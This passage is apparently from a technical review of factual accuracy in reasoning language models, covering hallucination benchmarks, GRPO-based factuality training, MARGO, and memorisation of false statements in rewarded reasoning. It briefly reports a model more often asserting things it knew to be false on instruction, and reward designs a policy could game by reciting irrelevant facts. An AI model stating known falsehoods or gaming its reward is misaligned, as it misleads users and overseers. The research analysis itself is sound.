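On that estimate, QwQ made about 70 claims per answer and Qwen2.5 about 42, but only about five of the 28 extra claims had support. QwQ therefore seems to have become more prone to adding unsupported claims. R1 made only about four more claims than V3, roughly 59 against 55, but had fewer supported claims. Adding more claims can't explain that drop, so R1 appears to have become less accurate per claim.

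It is hard to tell whether thinking or training caused this. A model may retrieve one birth date by focusing its chain of thought on it, but it can't focus as closely on each of 60 claims. Training is at least as likely a cause. Song and colleagues found that rewarding only correct answers in mathematics made a chat model far less likely to refuse unanswerable problems. R1 and QwQ went through much more training of that general kind.

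Comparing a hybrid model with thinking on and off can't show whether reasoning training increased its factual errors, because both modes use the same weights. If training on mathematics made the model more inclined to guess, it may guess more in both modes. A complete test would compare one model before and after reasoning training, with thinking on and off in each version. For long answers, even comparing the two modes of a single model is rare, although *MARGO*, a factuality training method, includes such a comparison.

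There is good evidence that a chain of thought need not make long answers less accurate. Chen and colleagues trained a chat model with a factuality reward, and the resulting model, which reasons before it answers, was much more precise than the original.

### Frontier models in late 2026

Most of the models in these comparisons are now old. More recent figures come from *AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark by the testing company Artificial Analysis (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). Models answer 6,000 difficult questions on subjects such as law, health and software, without search and with an instruction to admit when they don't know. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

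The benchmark's "hallucination rate" has a narrower meaning than the error rate above. It divides wrong answers by all the questions that the model failed to get right, including those it declined:

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly correct} + \text{declined}}$$

A model that knows 90% of the answers and guesses at the rest has a hallucination rate of 100%, although it is wrong on only 10% of questions. At the benchmark's launch in November 2025, only three of 36 models had a net score above zero. The table combines the launch results with two later sets from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard, published during 2026, and the latest results from *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026). Some figures are calculated from the others and are approximate.

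| Model and effort setting | Correct | Wrong | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 5 | 49% |
| GPT-5, high | 39% | 49% | −10 | 81% |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 57% | 37% | 20 | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, maximum | 67% | 24% | 43 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum | 79% | 12% | 67 | 57% |

Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy and net score of any model on the current version. That version leaves out questions that had become too easy, and most models score lower on it, so the latest improvement is probably larger than the table shows.

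The best models now make far fewer factual errors, mostly because they have learned more facts. They have improved much less at declining to answer when they lack the knowledge. GPT-5.5 gave fewer wrong answers than GPT-5 but had a slightly higher hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model either gets wrong or declines to answer. For Fable 5.2, that rate is still more than half.

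Some models are much more cautious. Two versions of Gemini 4, Carbon and Argon, have hallucination rates of 4%, the lowest on the current leaderboard, though neither is among the top three for accuracy or net score. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate. On the earlier version, the lowest rate was 1%, from a model with about a billion parameters in non-thinking mode. A model can therefore have a low hallucination rate on this measure with very little factual knowledge.

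Developers' reports describe the same trade-off between answering and abstaining. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions without search. It gave more correct answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower. Mythos 5.1 also more often followed instructions to assert things it knew to be false when it judged the harm to be low, and better recall wouldn't prevent those false statements.

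Published scores don't always show how a model performs with more and less reasoning. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra reported the model's best score across effort settings, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026). Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune that OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) didn't always explain its evaluations properly. On a hallucination test, a best score across settings would hide whether the model made more errors when it reasoned for longer, as GPT-5 did.

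## Factuality training with and without a chain of thought

Chen and colleagues at Meta started with a chat model, taught it to reason and then trained it for factuality, so their gain in precision could come from either change. The Qwen3 models in the binary-reward experiment could already reason, so factuality training alone explains their gain. But that experiment doesn't show whether the same training would have worked on direct answers.

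A good test would train two copies of one model on the same questions with the same reward. One copy would write a chain of thought before each answer and the other would answer directly. Comparing only the finished models would be misleading, because thinking can help or hurt before any training. The quantity of interest is the difference between two gains:

$$(A_T^{\text{after}} - A_T^{\text{before}}) - (A_N^{\text{after}} - A_N^{\text{before}})$$

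Here A measures factual accuracy, T stands for thinking and N for non-thinking. If the result is positive, the training works better when the model reasons first.

### The closest matched comparison

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) come close to this test in *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization*. For comparison with their own training method, MARGO, they trained two Qwen3 models with ordinary GRPO, once with thinking always on and once with it always off. Both runs used the same questions and the same reward, which was +1 if a judge model matched the answer to a stored key and −1 otherwise, plus 0.05 for correct formatting. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over six sets of short questions.

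| Model and mode | Before training | After ordinary GRPO | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, direct | 20.29% | 21.11% | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking | 22.81% | 23.31% | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-8B, direct | 25.72% | 26.70% | 0.98 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking | 27.59% | 27.92% | 0.33 |

Training helped slightly more when the models answered directly, but every gain was below one percentage point. At face value, the gains don't depend on reasoning, though there is very little benefit to compare.

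The choice of training questions probably kept the gains small. The researchers sampled six answers per mode to each question in the TriviaQA training set and kept the questions on which one mode did much better than the other. For the 4B model, they kept a question if thinking was right all six times and direct answering was never right, or if direct answering was right at least five more times than thinking. On these questions, each mode's rollouts are almost all right or almost all wrong, so single-mode GRPO has little to learn from. Questions that each mode answers correctly about half the time would make a much better test.

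The reward also doesn't penalize a false answer more than a declined one. The judge can label an answer "not attempted", but the researchers counted such answers as wrong in both training and testing. The table therefore shows whether the models recalled more correct answers, and they could have done so while also making more errors.

### MARGO's mixed groups

MARGO addresses the errors that thinking introduces, which average scores hide because thinking also corrects other answers. When the Maryland group turned on thinking in the untrained Qwen3-8B, 11.74% of its TriviaQA answers changed from wrong to right and 7.50% from right to wrong. Models from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters showed a similar pattern, at 10–12% and 5–8%. On Natural Questions, the two effects nearly cancelled out for the 8B model, at 9.42% and 8.12%. In one example, a model without thinking correctly answered "Australia"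 when asked which country administers Christmas Island, but with thinking it confused the island with British territories and answered "the United Kingdom".

Wang and colleagues call the spoiled answers "thinking-induced hallucinations". That term is too strong, because some may be refusals, which count as wrong, and others may be due to chance, since the models sample their answers. If a model has a 50% chance of being right in either mode, a quarter of its answers will seem spoiled and a quarter corrected, even though thinking made no difference. Comparing two direct runs would show how much of the 7.50% is due to chance.

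MARGO puts both modes in one GRPO group. For each question, the policy writes six answers with thinking and two without, and GRPO compares all eight. Let α be the share of thinking rollouts, here 0.75, and let μ_T and μ_N be the average rewards in the two modes. The group's average reward is then αμ_T + (1 − α)μ_N. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation, a thinking rollout with reward R has the advantage

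$$R - \alpha\mu_T - (1-\alpha)\mu_N = (R - \mu_T) + (1-\alpha)(\mu_T - \mu_N)$$

The first term on the right is the advantage a thinking answer would have in an all-thinking group. The second is (1 − α) times the value of thinking on that question, so it is negative when thinking makes answers worse. Suppose two of the six thinking answers and both direct answers are right. In an all-thinking group where one in three answers is right, a right answer has an advantage of 1.33 and a wrong one −0.67. In the mixed group, these fall to 1.00 and −1.00, and each direct answer has an advantage of 1.00.

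In an idealised version of training, however, the extra term has no effect on average. The prompt determines whether the model thinks, so for a given question the term adds the same constant c to the advantage of every thinking rollout. Averaged over all the answers y that the policy might write, its contribution to the update is

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\, c\, \nabla \log \pi(y) = c\, \nabla \sum_y \pi(y) = 0$$

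because the probabilities always add up to 1. Any benefit must therefore come from something this calculation leaves out. One possibility is GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which now depends on both modes. Another is that the two modes share weights, so practice in one may help the other. The researchers themselves say that their analysis describes the advantages and doesn't guarantee where training will end up.

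With thinking enabled, MARGO raised average accuracy to 25.49% for the 4B model and 29.57% for the 8B model, about two points more than ordinary GRPO. It scored highest on all six question sets, and accuracy on competition mathematics rose slightly. The KL coefficient β was 0.001, and the researchers report no runs with other values, so the penalty's effect is unknown.

MARGO's advantage over ordinary GRPO probably comes largely from the selected questions, which suit mixed groups and give single-mode groups little to learn from. When the researchers trained the 4B model with MARGO on random TriviaQA questions instead, it averaged 22.85%, almost the same as before training. Oddly, the 8B model gained about 44 correct answers on SimpleQA-Verified but only about 34 on the full SimpleQA, although SimpleQA-Verified contains 1,000 of SimpleQA's roughly 4,300 questions, with some corrections. The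 corrections or chance could explain this, but SimpleQA-Verified accounts for more than a third of the model's average gain.

### Matched pairs with a different reward

Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, ran a cleaner comparison, but their reward model predicted which answers people prefer rather than scoring factuality. They trained Llama and Qwen models on 7,500 real user prompts, and compared each thinking model with a non-thinking one that had the same starting model, prompts and reward. In most pairs, they first fine-tuned both models on answers from Google's Gemini, removing the reasoning from the non-thinking model's examples.

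The thinking models were clearly better at general chat. The researchers also tested factual recall on PopQA. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before GRPO (but after any warm-up) and after GRPO.

| Starting model | Direct | Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, with warm-up | 26.4 → 24.5 | 30.5 → 30.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no warm-up | 25.2 → 29.5 | 20.7 → 31.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with warm-up | 31.1 → 31.8 | 32.5 → 34.0 |
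| Qwen2.5-7B, with warm-up | 21.1 → 24.4 | 22.0 → 22.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no warm-up | 23.1 → 25.2 | 23.0 → 24.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with warm-up | 21.1 → 21.9 | 21.8 → 22.5 |

The thinking model finished ahead in four of the six pairs. But in the pair with the widest final gap, 5.8 points, 4.1 points of that gap was already present before reinforcement learning. Thinking models gained more than direct-answering models in the three Llama pairs and less in the three Qwen pairs. The largest gain, 10.5 points, came from a pretrained Llama model that did badly at first with the thinking prompt, so much of that gain may reflect learning the format.

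These results don't consistently show that reinforcement learning improves recall more when a model thinks. On MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of a broad knowledge test, the non-thinking model scored higher in four of the six pairs. The original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also scored 36.4% on PopQA, higher than either of the models that Bhaskar and colleagues trained from it. A factuality reward could have produced a different pattern, and the PopQA scores measure only correct answers, so they don't show how many false answers the models gave.

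### Factuality training on direct answers

Factuality training can work without a chain of thought. Tian and colleagues (2023) used preference training to more than halve the errors in biographies written by Llama-2, which answered directly.

In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, the Baidu group used its own reward to train the chat model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to answer directly, without a chain of thought. Precision on biographies rose from 61.1% to 65.0%. On LongWiki, precision rose from 54.8% to 58.0% and recall from 54.8% to 70.8%. The group concludes that its method doesn't rely on thinking, and the results do support the claim that it works without it. With thinking, biography precision rose by 14.4 points when training started from the pretrained model and by 7.0 when it started from a reasoning model, compared with 3.9 for the chat model without thinking. However,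 the chat model started from a much higher score and trained on a slightly different reward, so the experiment can't show whether the method works equally well in both modes.

TruthRL, which scores an abstention between a correct answer and an error, can also be roughly compared with and without a chain of thought. Wei and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to reason before answering. Without retrieval, its wrong answers on Natural Questions fell from 49.2% to 30.9%, while correct answers stayed at about 44%. When Gao and colleagues re-ran TruthRL for *KARL*, the model answered without a chain of thought, and wrong answers fell by about 44 points and correct answers by about 4. The reward reduced errors in both cases, but the larger reduction without reasoning may simply reflect the training data, since Gao and colleagues trained on Natural Questions and Wei and colleagues on CRAG.

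Several other differences make it hard to isolate the effect of reasoning, even in well-matched pairs:

- **Computation.** Qwen3-8B wrote about 1,090 tokens per TriviaQA question with thinking on, and a direct answer to such a question can be a few words. Extra tokens can improve recall even when they are meaningless filler, as Gekhman and colleagues found, so a benefit from thinking may not come from the content of the reasoning.
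- **Supervised training.** A chat model usually needs a supervised stage to learn the thinking format. In the Meta experiment, that stage alone supplied almost half of the total gain in precision.
- **Willingness to answer.** Thinking changes how often a model attempts a question, and so does factuality training. A score that counts only correct answers can't separate better recall from more guessing.

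### False statements in rewarded reasoning

Most of these rewards judge only the final answer. If the answer is right, GRPO also makes the reasoning before it more likely, including any false statements. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Atmakuru and Goyal, 2026) tests whether models learn those statements. In the paper's illustration, a model writes in its reasoning that Mount Everest is in Arizona and 3,000 metres tall, withdraws both claims, and gives the correct final answer.

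They trained six open models from the Qwen and Olmo families, using GRPO without a KL penalty. One set of runs used TriviaQA, and the other used QuALITY, a set of questions about long texts that the models first studied in additional pretraining. GPT-4.1-mini extracted one false statement per question from rollouts with correct answers and turned it into a multiple-choice question. The false statement counted as the correct answer, alongside three plausible alternatives.

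At each of several checkpoints during training, the researchers recorded whether the model chose the false statement. For a false statement h, the memorisation score is

$$m(h) = \text{average recall after the rewarded update} - \text{recall just before it}$$

Recall of the rewarded false statements rose by 4.83 percentage points on average. The increase appeared in all six models and lasted through a second pass over the data. By comparison, recall of false statements from the models' reasoning on questions outside the training set rose by only 0.17 points.

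Retracting a false statement made almost no difference. On TriviaQA, the scores for retracted and unretracted statements differed by no more than 0.18 points in any model. This is plausible because GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, so the update makes "Everest is in Arizona" more likely along with the correction that follows it.

Memorisation was stronger for harder questions, possibly because correct answers to them receive larger advantages. In a group of eight with one correct answer, that answer has an advantage of 2.65. If seven are correct, each has an advantage of 0.38, one seventh as much. Dr. GRPO, which omits the division by the standard deviation, would not remove this imbalance, because the ratio would still be seven to one.

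The models also became less likely to reject the false statements. When the researchers replaced one of the alternatives with "None of the above", the models chose that option 7.23 points less often after the rewarded update than before.

A light KL penalty (β = 0.001) did little to help. The average memorisation score on QuALITY fell from 5.66 to 5.14, and the score rose slightly in one of the six models. A penalty this small allows a lot of drift, so a heavier one might still help, but it would also slow the learning of correct answers because the true and false parts of a rollout share one advantage.

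This is good evidence that the models learn from their own false statements, but it doesn't show that they tell users more falsehoods. Atmakuru and Goyal acknowledge that choosing one of four options is much easier than producing a statement unprompted, so they also measured the probability of each false statement given the original question. That probability rose sharply after the rewarded update. Accuracy on test questions still improved over two passes through the data, by an average of about 3 points on TriviaQA and 9 on QuALITY. But the harm could be considerable over a long training run, because 27% to 55% of the sentences in the reasoning contained a false statement.

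Questions outside the training set are also an imperfect control, because training on a question may make a model more familiar with everything it tends to say about the subject. False statements from low-scoring rollouts on the same questions would have been a better control. The experiment did not include models that answer without a chain of thought. These models have no hidden reasoning to memorise, but rewarding a long answer as a whole can reinforce the false claims in it in the same way.

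### Rewarding the reasoning itself

One remedy is to check the reasoning as well as the answer. Li and Ng proposed such a method in 2025, factuality-aware step-wise policy optimization (FSPO). According to Atmakuru and Goyal, this line of work verifies each sentence of the reasoning. They also report that Li and Ng attribute the hallucinations of reasoning models to unstable updates, randomness in sampling, and training that settles on poor solutions.

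Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *KnowRL*, reward supported statements in the reasoning. GPT-4o-mini splits the chain of thought into single facts, and a smaller model checks each against Wikipedia. A correct answer earns 2. A wrong answer earns

$$-1 + \min\left(\frac{\text{supported facts}}{15},\, 1\right)$$

and correct formatting adds 1, while incorrect formatting subtracts 1. A wrong answer with fifteen supported facts in its reasoning therefore scores one point more than a wrong answer with none. This gives GRPO something to learn from when every rollout is wrong. But the reward never deducts anything for false statements, and it ignores the reasoning completely when the answer is right, which is exactly the case that Atmakuru and Goyal studied. A policy can also earn more by reciting irrelevant facts.

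Ren and colleagues tested the method on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model. The SimpleQA column counts only attempted questions. TruthfulQA's questions are about common misconceptions, and its score measures word overlap with reference answers.

| Training | SimpleQA | Chinese SimpleQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9 | 11.2 | 33.1 |
| Warm-up, then reward for format only | 3.7 | 14.4 | 36.8 |
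| Format and supported facts | 6.2 | 14.6 | 37.8 |
| Format and correct answer | 4.0 | 13.8 | 37.8 |
| All three | 4.6 | 13.9 | 38.2 |

Most of the improvement came before the reward for facts was added. A supervised warm-up followed by a reward for formatting alone achieved about two thirds of the full method's gain on SimpleQA and exceeded its gain on the Chinese version. Adding the reward for facts then raised the SimpleQA score from 3.7% to 6.2%, which is the best evidence for that reward. But about two thirds of this increase disappeared when Ren and colleagues also rewarded correct answers. Without the warm-up, the reward for facts lowered the SimpleQA score from 2.4% to 1.6%. With scores this low, a few lucky guesses could account for some of the differences.

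Penalising false statements in the reasoning also has problems. Wang and colleagues, who trained MiMo-7B and Qwen3-4B on short and long questions, tried three versions of their reward. The first checked only the answer, the second checked every claim in the chain of thought, and the third checked a summary the model wrote of its reasoning. All three policies reasoned before answering, so the experiment tests the effect of supervising a chain of thought, not of having one.

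Checking the full chain of thought was expensive, and it improved answers about a supplied text but made LongFact answers worse. The researchers suspect that the judge counted tentative or later corrected steps as false claims. Checking a summary avoids that problem, and they used this method for their main models. The table compares the method's factual precision with that of the answer-only reward.

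| Model and what the reward checked | Supplied text | Biographies | LongFact |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-7B, answer only | 95.4% | 32.7% | 90.5% |
| MiMo-7B, with summary | 94.0% | 27.2% | 91.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, answer only | 92.6% | 52.2% | 96.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, with summary | 93.1% | 75.7% | 97.3% |

The only large differences were on biographies, where the summary helped Qwen considerably and hurt MiMo. The biography test had 100 prompts, and the models trained with the summary refused 20% to 30% of them, so a few long answers could change these figures substantially. Overall, the researchers found no significant gain on long answers from supervising the chain of thought.

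Wei and colleagues also found no gain on short questions from adding a score for reasoning quality to TruthRL's reward. On CRAG with retrieval, the original reward gave a net score (correct minus wrong answers) of 37.2, while three ways of adding the reasoning score gave 37.0, 36.1 and 35.6. Training on outcomes alone had already raised the reasoning score from 50.2% to 56.6%.

Two of the three combinations also had awkward incentives. One multiplied the outcome reward by 1 plus the reasoning score, so a wrong answer with good reasoning was penalized more than one with bad reasoning. Another multiplied the reward for a correct answer by its reasoning score, so a correct answer with worthless reasoning received no more than "I don't know". The third added the two scores, which avoids both problems. It raised the reasoning score further, to 59.1%, but still slightly lowered the net score.

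These experiments don't rule out a better reward for reasoning, but anyone designing one would have to decide how to treat false statements that the model later retracts. Ignoring these statements lets the model memorise them, while penalising them may discourage it from proposing an answer and then checking it. One untested option is to leave the retracted sentences out of the update, much as Liu and Wang left out the tokens that express confidence. The model could then still learn from the correction and the final answer without GRPO directly reinforcing the mistake.
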